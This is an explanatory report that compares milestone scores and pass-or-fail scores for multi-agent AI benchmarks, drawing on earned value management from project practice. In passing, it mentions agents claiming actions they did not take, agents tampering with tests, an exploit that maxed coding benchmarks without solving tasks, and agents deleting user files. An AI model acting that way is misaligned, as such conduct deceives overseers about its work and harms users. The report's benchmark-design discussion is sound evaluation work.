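# Milestone Scores and Final-Outcome Scores for Multi-Agent AI Systems: What Project Management Predicts

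## How projects and agent benchmarks measure unfinished work

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and coordinate to finish it. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Benchmark designers can score only the finished result, as a pass or a fail, or they can also give credit for milestones. Milestones are intermediate results, defined in advance, that a program or a person can check.

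A team can pass every procedural milestone and still fail the task. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) gave teams of four or five agents bug reports from real open-source projects. In the simplest scenarios, one agent writes the fix, another reviews it, a third approves it for the files it touches, and a fourth records the test runs and submits the patch. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.7 carried out every required step in all 50 of these scenarios. When the researchers ran the projects' own tests on the 50 patches, 27 patches fixed the bug and 23 did not.

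Ten of the 23 failed patches could not be applied to the real project because of a flaw in the benchmark. The files that the agents edited open with a two-line comment that the original files lack, and a patch that includes either line will not apply. Nobody knows how many of the ten would otherwise have worked, but even if all of them had, 13 of the 50 completed procedures would still have produced a failed patch. Newer models show the same gap on files with the same flaw. When their teams completed the procedure, between 63% and 81% of the patches failed, depending on the model. Another 45 patches were correct even though the team never finished the procedure.

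Scoring those 23 runs at zero would rank them with a team that never opened the file, while giving them full marks would count broken software as delivered. Project managers have faced this problem since the 1960s, because they have to report every month how much a half-built ship or a half-written program is worth. Their main tool is earned value management, which credits unfinished work at its budgeted cost. They have had decades to learn where such credit misleads, and their experience may predict what happens when benchmark designers credit the unfinished work of AI teams. No published work seems to have applied earned value to scoring agent teams, so applying these lessons to them is an inference that only results from agents can confirm.

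### Agents, verifiers and judges

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model reads the task, calls a tool to edit a file or query a database, and uses the result to choose its next action, until it stops or runs out of turns. Several agents form a multi-agent system when they hold different roles, information or permissions and pass messages or files between them. Wang and colleagues fixed the roles in advance. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering, lets each system organise itself. Its tasks are designed to require teamwork, and each has three to ten substantial, linked branches of work.

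After a run ends, a program called a verifier tests whether the final state meets the task's requirements. In Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, the verifier examines the environment as the agent left it, and a run succeeds only with full credit, according to *When Agents Fail* (2026). If the final state is correct, the run counts as a success even if the software behind the run later records an abnormal exit. This kind of pass-or-fail result is a final-outcome score, and its average over all tasks is the success rate.

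A partial score takes the individual checks and adds them up. *ClawForge* (2026), another benchmark for command-line agents, has a typical formula. If a task has n checks, and check i has the weight wᵢ and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, then

partial score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights and all-or-nothing checks, this is the share of checks that the run passed. Chen and colleagues report such a share as their Progress Score. The best system they tested achieved 23.88% of the goals on average, and no system fully resolved more than three of the 48 tasks (6.25%).

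The gap was wider still in *FACET* (2026), a study of command-line tasks without agent teams. Runs passed 89.40% of the individual checks, but only 20.94% of completed runs passed every check. Arithmetic alone can produce a gap this large. If a task has 14 checks and each passes independently with a probability of 0.894, all 14 will pass in about 21% of runs. Real checks are not independent, though. *FACET* warns that one underlying error may cause several checks to fail, while a single failed check may represent a critical requirement. The number of failed checks is therefore a poor guide to how much repair a run needs.

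In a team, the error may be a mismatch between two members' work. In one MAC-Bench run, one worker's training bookings disagreed with another's calendar entries for 11 of 20 volunteers. A round of correction reduced the mismatches to six, where they stayed. Chen and colleagues also deliberately damaged correct solutions to see how the scores would change. In a housing task, they changed an allocation without updating the handover that depended on it, and the Progress Score fell to 75%. In a task on Jinja, a software library, they altered existing error information that the team was required to leave alone. The verifier rejected the result, but the Progress Score was 100% because all five goals still counted as achieved. A partial score covers only the listed goals, and leaving existing work intact was not one of them.

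An ordinary program cannot check some requirements, such as whether an email suits its context or whether an edited image looks as the user wanted. For these, designers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades a run or decides whether it reached a milestone. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks with about 27 checkpoints (a common name for milestones) each, limits its use of judges. They answer yes-or-no checklists and account for 11.53% of the total score, and no task depends on them for more than half of its score.

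The verifier in OSWorld 2.0 compares the final state with all the checkpoints at once, in no fixed order, and MAC-Bench works similarly. A milestone in these benchmarks is therefore more a part of the end result than an event along the way, and a team that reaches one and then undoes it gets no credit for it. A project manager's milestones, by contrast, have dates, and someone checks them while the work is under way.

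### Dividing the work and fixing the plan

Earned value begins with a work breakdown structure, which the Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions* describe as a "product-oriented family tree". The tree for a house, for example, divides it into foundation, walls, roof and other parts, then divides each of these again. The pieces under a branch must cover all of its work without overlapping, or some work would earn credit twice and some would never earn any. The lowest level of the tree consists of work packages, each of which is a task or a group of tasks. Managers plan the work, measure progress and compute earned value at this level.

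A milestone is a schedule entry with no duration that marks a start, an interim step or an end. Within a long work package, managers set smaller milestones, sometimes called inch-stones, so that they have something to measure in every accounting period. Once every package has an approved budget and dates, the packages together form the baseline, which is the plan used to measure progress. Changing the baseline requires a formal procedure, because otherwise a team that fell behind could rewrite its plan to appear on schedule.

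Chen and colleagues took a similar approach when they built MAC-Bench. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, split each one repeatedly into subtasks with their own objectives, inputs and outputs, and recorded the result as a tree that closely resembles a work breakdown structure. A building crew works from the baseline, but the designers of MAC-Bench hide the underlying structure from the agents, who receive only a description of the task, the starting files or records and the operations they may use.

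### Planned value, actual cost and earned value

Three quantities carry the method, all of them in the same unit, usually money or hours:

- Planned value (PV) is the budgeted cost of the work that the team should have completed by now.
- Actual cost (AC) is what the completed work really cost.
- Earned value (EV) is the budgeted cost of the work the team has actually completed, whatever it really cost.

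Booz Allen Hamilton's *Earned Value Management Tutorial Module 5* (2017), a training text on the US Energy Department's website, shows why a manager needs all three figures. In its example, a software design job has a budget of $15,000, spread evenly over the five months from January to May. By the end of March, PV is $9,000 and AC is $3,200. The work completed by then had a budget of only $3,100, so EV is $3,100. The team has spent little because it has done little of the planned work, but a manager who saw only PV and AC could think the job was well under budget.

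The cost performance index (CPI) is EV divided by AC, and a value below 1 means the work cost more than budgeted. The schedule performance index (SPI) is EV divided by PV, and a value below 1 means the work is behind schedule. The design job has a CPI of 3,100/3,200, or 0.97, and an SPI of 3,100/9,000, or 0.34, so its costs are close to budget but it is far behind schedule. Dividing EV by the whole budget gives the percentage complete, which is 21% for this job.

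The word "value" can mislead, because EV is an amount of budgeted work. It does not measure what the product is worth to the customer or, as critics object, how good the work is.

Percent complete is the same calculation as a partial score if the weights are the milestones' budgets and each check is all-or-nothing. Both then equal EV divided by the total budget. This equivalence is an inference from the two definitions, but benchmark weights either reflect the designer's opinion of what matters or are equal, and do not normally come from cost estimates. Most benchmarks also lack a schedule for the middle of a run, so PV has no counterpart until the end. At the deadline all the work should be complete, so PV equals the total budget and SPI equals the partial score. On this reading, a Progress Score of 24% corresponds to an SPI of 0.24 at the delivery date.

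### From missile contracts to federal rules

The method grew out of American weapons contracts. In 1957 the US Navy introduced a planning technique called PERT for its Polaris missile programme, and by 1962 the Defense Department, NASA and the aerospace industry had a version that linked costs to individual pieces of work. Contractors found it burdensome, and variants multiplied. In 1967 the department instead issued 35 criteria that a contractor's own control system had to meet.

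Many project managers ignored the criteria or left them to financial analysts. Earned value gained standing in 1991, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft over performance problems that earned value data had exposed. Later in the decade, industry took charge of the criteria, which by then numbered 32, and turned them into a standard called EIA-748. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2004-019, Earned Value Management System (EVMS)* (2006), a final rule published in the Federal Register, added earned value to the US government's general purchasing regulation.

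The requirement to use earned value still rests on Circular A-11 from the White House budget office, to which all the agencies' own rules refer, according to *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)* by Humphreys & Associates, a consultancy that sells earned value services. A revision of the standard in February 2026 cut the number of guidelines from 32 to 27. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, sets the thresholds for defence contracts in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, effective from 1 February 2026. Contractors must use earned value on cost or incentive contracts of $50 million or more. At $100 million or more, a government agency must also have determined that their system complies with the standard. NASA has aligned its thresholds with these. The requirement now covers fewer contracts.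 The defence threshold was previously $20 million, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 raised the size at which a weapons programme counts as a major system, so the obligation will lapse for many, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*.

Two of the defence provisions are relevant to AI teams. The department discourages earned value on firm-fixed-price contracts of any size, presumably because a buyer who pays a set price for a finished product does not pay for overruns and has less need to track them. Someone who wants only a final-outcome score is in a similar position. The department also exempts contracts that are primarily for software. This complicates the comparison, because many agent benchmarks consist of software work, and the customer with the longest experience of earned value does not require it there.

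A legal mandate is also not evidence that a method works. Burba (2015), in *EVM*, an article for the Project Management Institute's magazine, collected mostly favourable views from practitioners, but one, a project scheduler, said that people on projects often see earned value as "a box to check for government reporting". Humphreys & Associates make much the same complaint, although they have commercial reasons to think otherwise.

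### Rules for crediting an open work package

A finished work package earns its whole budget, and an unstarted one earns nothing. Before work begins, managers choose a rule for each package that sets how much it earns when partly finished.

The simplest methods are fixed formulas. Under 0/100, a package earns nothing until it is finished, when it earns its full budget. Under 50/50, it earns half when work starts and half when work ends, and under 25/75 it earns a quarter at the start and the rest at the end. Nobody has to judge how far along the work is. Booz Allen Hamilton recommends fixed formulas for packages shorter than about three months and considers them "not very effective" for longer ones. That is because, under 0/100, a large package that is still unfinished after a year of good progress has earned no more credit than one nobody has started.

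Weighted milestones suit longer work packages. Each milestone has its own share of the budget, which the team earns only when the milestone is complete. In the tutorial's building-design example, the site inspection is worth 100, the first design phase 150 and the second 200. The team finishes the inspection in January and earns 100. It earns nothing in February because the first design phase is only 70% done at the end of the month. A variant of the rule gives partial credit, so the team would earn 105 of the 150 in February, but someone has to judge that the phase is 70% done.

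Estimated percent complete uses no milestones and relies entirely on that judgement. The manager of the package makes what the tutorial calls an "educated guess", multiplies it by the budget and records the result as EV. The manager must support the guess in writing, but is still judging their own performance.

Project managers use apportioned effort for work that is hard to measure directly but varies in proportion to work they can measure. In a factory, for example, if the earned value of production is 40% of its budget, the earned value of inspection is also 40% of its budget.

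Level of effort covers support work without a measurable output, such as managing the project. Each month the package automatically earns the credit planned for that month, so EV always equals PV and SPI is always 1, even if no one does any work. The method can be misapplied to work that does have a measurable output. Malone and Edwards (2019), in *A Program Manager's Guide to Reliable Subcontractor Reporting*, warn that contractors may choose it for their subcontractors because proper measurement is difficult and slow, and that this can lead to erroneous progress reports.

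Agent benchmarks have a weak parallel to level of effort. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tasks on Apple desktop computers, some checkpoints test whether the agent has left existing files undamaged. An agent that does nothing passes them, and combinations of model and software that never completed a task still got a small score. GPT-5.4 passed 48.6% of the tasks that span several applications and scored 64.1% on their checkpoints. An unknown part of the difference is credit for leaving files undamaged.

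Official advice favours rules that leave little to opinion. *Summary Of Measures Of Earned Value*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, lists the rules in a rough order of preference. Fixed formulas come first, followed by counts of identical units and weighted milestones. Percent complete is lower on the list, described as "satisfactory, if based on objective metrics".

### One project under four rules

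Applying different rules to the same facts shows how much the choice of rule matters. In this example, a project consists of one work package with a budget of 100. By today the plan called for work worth 60, and the team has spent 70. The four milestones have weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The team has completed the first two and says the work is 75% done.

| Crediting rule | EV | CPI (EV/70) | SPI (EV/60) |
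|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Weighted milestones | 30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Estimated percent complete | 75 | 1.07 | 1.25 |

The work is the same in every row, and nobody has misreported it. Depending on how progress is measured, the project has either achieved nothing or is ahead of schedule and under budget. Managers often forecast the final cost by dividing the total budget by CPI, which gives 93 using the team's own estimate and 233 using the weighted milestones. The example doesn't show how accurate such forecasts are in practice. The choice of weights also changes the score. With four equal milestones of 25, the same two completions would earn 50 instead of 30.

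Smaller packages make the choice of rule matter less, because the rules give different results only for open work. In the tutorial's house-building project, two packages are finished and two are open on 31 January. With 25/75 on one open package and an estimate on the other, the project's CPI is 1.02. Using 0/100 for both open packages lowers it to 0.73, and using 50/50 raises it to 1.17. This range is narrower than the one in the table, but it is still wide enough to turn a saving into an overrun, because the open packages account for more than half of the money.

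Now suppose the example is an AI team at the end of its run. Its final-outcome score is 0. Its partial score is 30% with the designer's weights and 50% with equal weights. If the team reports its own progress, or a lenient LLM judge accepts the team's account, the partial score could be 75%. A final-outcome score in effect applies the 0/100 rule to the entire task as a single work package, which the tutorial advises against when the package is long.

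That advice, however, comes from people who want to steer a project while it is under way, and a benchmark score arrives after the run is over. Most projects also continue until the work is finished, when every package has earned its full budget and all the crediting rules give the same total. An agent team stops when its agents judge the work complete or run out of turns, often with work unfinished, so the final score permanently reflects how the crediting rule treats that work.

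### Three positions on scoring agent teams

Benchmark designers take three approaches to scoring unfinished work. Some want to score only the finished result, because completed steps are of no use to someone who receives software that does not run. Others want to give credit for milestones, because under pass/fail scoring on long tasks, a team that missed one requirement gets the same zero as a team that never started. Still others want to score collaboration, because a team can succeed while one agent does all the work, or fail even though its members divided the task sensibly and kept one another informed.

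## The case for scoring only the finished result

A passenger who asks an airline's AI agents to move her to a later flight needs her reservation changed. If the agents find her booking, choose a suitable flight and work out the fare difference but never save the change, she still holds the old ticket, and a final-outcome score gives the run a zero. A team that skipped half of those steps but still changed the reservation would get full marks, because the passenger has no reason to care how it happened.

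The end state is also hard to dispute. The airline's database either contains the new reservation or doesn't, whereas reasonable people could disagree about whether the first team was halfway there. The agents' own account is weak evidence, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes verifiers automatically. These verifiers must rely on the database wherever it shows the answer, and they read the transcript only for what the database cannot show.

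A pass means the same thing whether one agent or five did the work, so a buyer can run a team and a single agent on the same tasks and see whether the extra agents are worth their cost. Milestones can make this comparison harder because some, such as "The reviewer approved the patch", don't apply to an agent working alone.

### How a program checks the end state

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bug reports and other requests that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the request and the code from before the fix. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should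 still pass afterward. A single failure in either set fails the run. Regression tests protect work outside the request, unlike MAC-Bench's list of goals in the Jinja example.

Customer service has no such tests, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares databases instead. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the records of a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product.

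In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can ask questions in any order and look up anything. This scoring method works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those with few or no successes.

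A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment where the agent works), a test suite, and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team began copying the finished files out of the agent's container and testing them in a separate one, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests. The files include database snapshots, formal proofs, and music scores.

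These benchmarks were built for single agents, but the same checks would work on a team's output. Scores have risen so fast that the maintainers keep having to find harder tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, lists top scores of 99.1% in *𝜏²-Bench Telecom* and 91.4% in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Top scores on newer tasks are lower. In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, added banking tasks in which the agent must find the right rules among 698 documents. The best model at the time passed about 25% of these tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, and the record has since risen to 51.3% in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*.

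### Success on every attempt

A business that runs the same process every day needs to know how often it will go wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. The same agent's pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%.

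To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

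Two agents with the same success rate can differ widely on pass^k, the chance of succeeding at a task in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 41%. One that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest has a pass^4 of 80%, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticise ordinary success rates for hiding this difference. Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

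The top-ranked model can change depending on whether the score measures single attempts or repeated success. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced a test of 80 data-analysis questions whose main score is pass^5, the share of questions a model solves on all five attempts. The best model at the time scored 54%. In later standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on pass^5 with 62.5%, but Inkling 2 Small leads on single attempts with 71.3%. Repeating each task therefore gets more information from a pass-or-fail score without adding milestones, but measuring pass^k requires at least k times as many runs.

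### Working software and budgeted work

Agile developers, who build software in short cycles, have made a similar argument against earned value. One of their principles is that working software is the primary measure of progress. Dr. Dobb's *Agile Newsletter 05/08* (2008) illustrates it with an invented project. The team claims 14% earned value when the client accepts the requirements, 20% after the architecture and 33% after the detailed design. It has reached 65%, partway through the programming, when the money runs out. Management asks the team to ship whatever it has, but several critical components don't exist yet and testing would take months, so the company gets nothing usable. The newsletter favors the 0/100 rule but concedes that tracking earned value is better than doing nothing.

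The blog Acquisition Talk quotes Anthony Mersino's example of how far budgeted cost can differ from value to the customer. He plans to buy his wife four Christmas presents at $50 each. After he buys the first three, the project has an earned value of $150 and is 75% complete. But of those three, the sweater is the wrong size and goes back to the shop, and the yoga mat and gift card mean little to her. The fourth present, a framed photo of the couple, makes her cry and goes on her dresser.

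The sweater also illustrates a criticism made by Paul Solomon and others, that earned value measures the quantity of work and leaves quality to other controls. A team can earn the full budget for a defective component unless the credit depends on passing a test. Much the same problem occurred with the SWE-Team-Bench teams that completed every step but submitted a broken patch.

In 2009, Congress required the Defense Department to report on earned value and discuss the merits of possible alternatives, according to Wifcon's *Earned value management (sec. 302)*. The department kept the method. Its 2011 memorandum, *Earned Value Management (EVM) Systems Performance, Oversight, and Governance*, ranks earned value among the most powerful management tools but describes it as "primarily a program management planning tool". An advocate of final-outcome scores could accept that assessment, since scoring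 a finished run involves no planning.

Agile practice supports a single pass-or-fail score less than its slogan suggests. In *Agile Metrics*, Hayes, Miller and colleagues (2014) explain to defence officials that agile teams replace interim documents and milestone ceremonies with usable software, usually every two to four weeks. A team's velocity is the amount of working software it delivers in each cycle, which amounts to applying the 0/100 rule to many small pieces and adding up the results. A manager who works this way gives credit for half a project if the finished half runs.

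### Near misses, idle runs and damage

Defenders of pass-or-fail scoring accept that a near miss gets the same zero as a run that did nothing, because the user can't rely on either result. They object only to adding up the individual checks and presenting the total as success. Developers can still read those checks to find out what went wrong.

This reply doesn't answer the main statistical argument for partial scores, which is that a benchmark can't rank teams when nearly all of them score zero. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty partly solves this problem. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0. But harder tasks only separate systems that can pass a fair number of them, and no system did on MAC-Bench.

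Some failed runs are worse than doing nothing. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as the same failure. τ-bench fails any run that makes an unwanted change to the database, but its lowest score is zero. Milestones may not fix this, since a team can pass several of them before it deletes the files. Rabanser and colleagues have an LLM judge look for broken constraints, and they weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster. Someone who opposes partial credit could consistently adopt this measure.

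### When the verifier is wrong

A final check is hard to dispute only if it is correct, and many are not. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the problems that passed this screening. It later audited 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three faults, only one of which is in the description.

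About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But some models solved flawed problems. GPT-5.2 passed 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it referred in its reasoning to release notes for a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected what a model had seen in training, so it stopped reporting them.

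OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. If so, the best model, with a pass rate of 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept an incomplete fix. Other benchmarks have similar flaws. The Princeton leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks.

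How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the instructions specified one database language and the tests required another. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). On this benchmark at least, the errors distorted the agents' scores far more than their ranking. Training on leaked solutions can distort the ranking too, because it can favour particular models.

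Defenders can also answer that a program that checks the finished result is easy to correct. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish changes to the task, which require new runs, from changes to the verifier, which require only regrading the saved results. The Terminal-Bench team reports that version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, and version 4.1 rescores the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers. A milestone from the middle of a run can be regraded only if someone saved the state at that moment.

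Milestone checks can also be wrong, and there are more of them, but partial scores are still safer in this respect. A team loses a fourteenth of its partial score if one of 14 equally weighted checks is faulty, but it loses its whole score if one test is faulty in a suite that must pass completely.

Good final checks also take a lot of work to write, and most real tasks come without them. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write checks from the task and its starting environment, then compared their verdicts with official ones that had been vetted. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their system scored 0.79 for customer service but only 0.47 for Terminal-Bench. Ordinary coding agents did worse. When they produced a working check at all, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which was also the most common flaw OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

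### What a pass leaves out

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass τ-bench and still break the rules. For example, an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, against the shop's policy, and still leave the database in the right state. They defended the check on the grounds that it was fast and objective, and difficult enough for the models of 2024. The argument about difficulty has weakened as scores have risen. The shop cares how the return was handled, even if the customer may not, so a designer can make confirmation a condition of passing and check the transcript for it without giving partial credit.

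A pass also doesn't show which agent or step produced it, or whether any agents were idle. Developers can investigate this indirectly by changing one part of a system and comparing success rates. When Buchanan and colleagues moved an OpenAI model from the agent program Codex to another, Terminus 2, its accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so they attributed the drop to running out of time rather than a lack of ability. A developer could replace or remove each member of an agent team in the same way. Testing a team of five would take at least five more sets of runs, and none of them would show where a failed run went wrong.

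## The case for scoring milestones

On *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, five of eight agents completed none of the tasks and two more completed less than 3%. People completed 82.62%. A developer can't tell from five scores of zero which agent came closest. Agent teams have the same problem on MAC-Bench.

Milestone scores can distinguish between runs that all failed. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models on nine kinds of task, from household chores in a text world to spreadsheet editing. Llama 2 13B succeeded on 2.1% of the tasks and Mistral 7B on 3.9%, but on average they got 18.9% and 24.6% of the way to completing a task.

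Milestones can also distinguish between kinds of failure that all score zero. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four models on 50 simulated banking tasks. In the half of the tasks where the user gives all the instructions at the start, the models made the right main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of those 574 they left some required actions undone. A pass rate counts these 173 attempts the same as those in which the model made the wrong decision. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) covers 100 household activities, 12 of which were never fully completed. Ten of the 12 earned some partial credit, so developers need to make those more reliable rather than teach them from scratch.

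Sometimes the diagnosis is simple. Ma and colleagues found that CodeLlama 34B often failed to issue the command that ends a task. It made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama 13B (30.0% against 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%). A developer could probably fix this easily, but until then users would be better off with the smaller model.

Progress may also appear in a partial score before many tasks succeed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a manager plans the work, an executor carries it out and an auditor checks each result before it counts as done. The model Qwen 3.7-Plus alone completed 2.8% of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the system using that model completed 8.3%, a difference of six tasks. The partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the three roles, because the system also operated the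 computer differently and produced 3.6 times as many output tokens.

Evaluators can score milestones and still keep the final-outcome score. *APEX-Agents* (2026) ranks agents only by the share of tasks on which they meet every criterion, because each criterion is a "must-have". It also reports the average share of criteria met, which it describes as potentially more informative for training.

### Who writes the milestones and who checks them

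Ma and colleagues wrote their own milestones. For the task "clean an egg and put it in microwave", the agent must open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Each step is worth a quarter of the score. A program detects each step by matching text patterns, and the progress rate is the highest share of milestones the agent reached at any point in the run. An agent that later undoes some of its work therefore keeps the credit, unlike in OSWorld 2.0.

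In project terms, these are weighted milestones with equal weights. For spreadsheets, the program instead compares the cells with a correct table, which is closer to counting finished units. The formula doesn't penalise a wrong order, but each milestone leads to the next, and Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems so that only one sequence reaches the goal. To check the measure, four of the researchers rated 60 runs for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.95 on every task, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, the raters belonged to the group that wrote the milestones, so their ratings may have matched the scores partly because both reflected the same idea of progress.

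Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Their score gives half its weight to finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the run earned every point, otherwise 0)

A run that earns four of five points scores 0.40, and one that earns all five scores 1.0. Each of the first four points adds 0.10, and the last adds 0.60. This is equivalent to applying weighted milestones to half the budget and the 0/100 rule to the other half.

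The researchers wrote the milestones and assigned points by importance, and someone who hadn't worked on the task reviewed the points. Short Python programs check most milestones, and 29% of the tasks also use an LLM judge. The order in which an agent reaches the milestones doesn't affect its score. In one example, an agent moves unfinished work to the next planning cycle (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It downloads the code but fails to run a test-coverage script (1 of 2), and it never writes the report (0 of 2) or revises it after feedback (0 of 1). It earns four of the eight points, which gives a score of 0.25. Creating the tasks took about 3,000 hours, or about 17 hours per task.

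The systems that Xu and colleagues tested included a team, OWL RolePlay, in which a main agent delegates web browsing to another agent. It completed 4.0% of the tasks and scored 11.3%, while OpenHands, a single agent using the same model, completed 8.6% and scored 16.7%. Without the half of the score that rewards completion, the team earned an average of about 19% of the points and the single agent about 25%. The team therefore earned three-quarters as many points but finished fewer than half as many tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, the team's browsing agent often ran out of steps and couldn't resume where it had stopped.

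*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone's functions, in which the order of steps matters. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while mobile service is off. The agent must turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, before it calls the messaging tool. The message database must then contain the right text and number. Project planners use PERT to draw similar networks of dependent steps.

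One expert wrote each scenario, and another tried to complete it, acting as the agent. Lu and colleagues then tested the milestones on several models. A program scores each milestone's similarity from 0 to 1, finds the best match that respects the required order, and takes the plain average. This is the variant of weighted milestones that allows partial credit, except that a formula replaces the manager's judgement.

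ToolSandbox also has "minefields", which are events that must not happen. If a run triggers one, its whole score becomes zero. Earned value has no equivalent rule. In one task that required the current time, GPT-4 had no tool for finding it and triggered a minefield by inventing a time and using it in a calculation. Minefields can also reward inactivity, which Lu and colleagues call a side effect. On tasks that the agent should recognise as impossible, Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, largely because Mistral rarely called tools.

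Researchers still use the benchmark, but they sometimes turn its score back into a pass or fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts any score above 0.55 as success, as an earlier study did. In the text message scenario, an agent could pass at that threshold by completing the first three milestones, even if the message never reached the database.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to work for many benchmarks. The researchers rewrite each requirement as a short sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". An LLM judge reads the transcript several times and decides by majority vote whether the agent met each requirement. All the sentences have equal weight. The researchers reused milestones from ToolSandbox but dropped its minefields and its graph, so order counts only if a sentence mentions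 it.

Their measure, MaxProgressRate@k, takes an agent's best partial score in k attempts at each task and averages these scores over all tasks. Each attempt is scored by the rule for equally weighted milestones, but project management has no equivalent of choosing the best attempt, because a project normally happens once. Taking the best of many attempts also removes most of the differences between models that milestones were supposed to reveal. On easy airline tasks with a simulated expert customer, five of six models scored a perfect 1.00 over 20 attempts, although their average progress over the same attempts ranged from 0.65 to 0.95.

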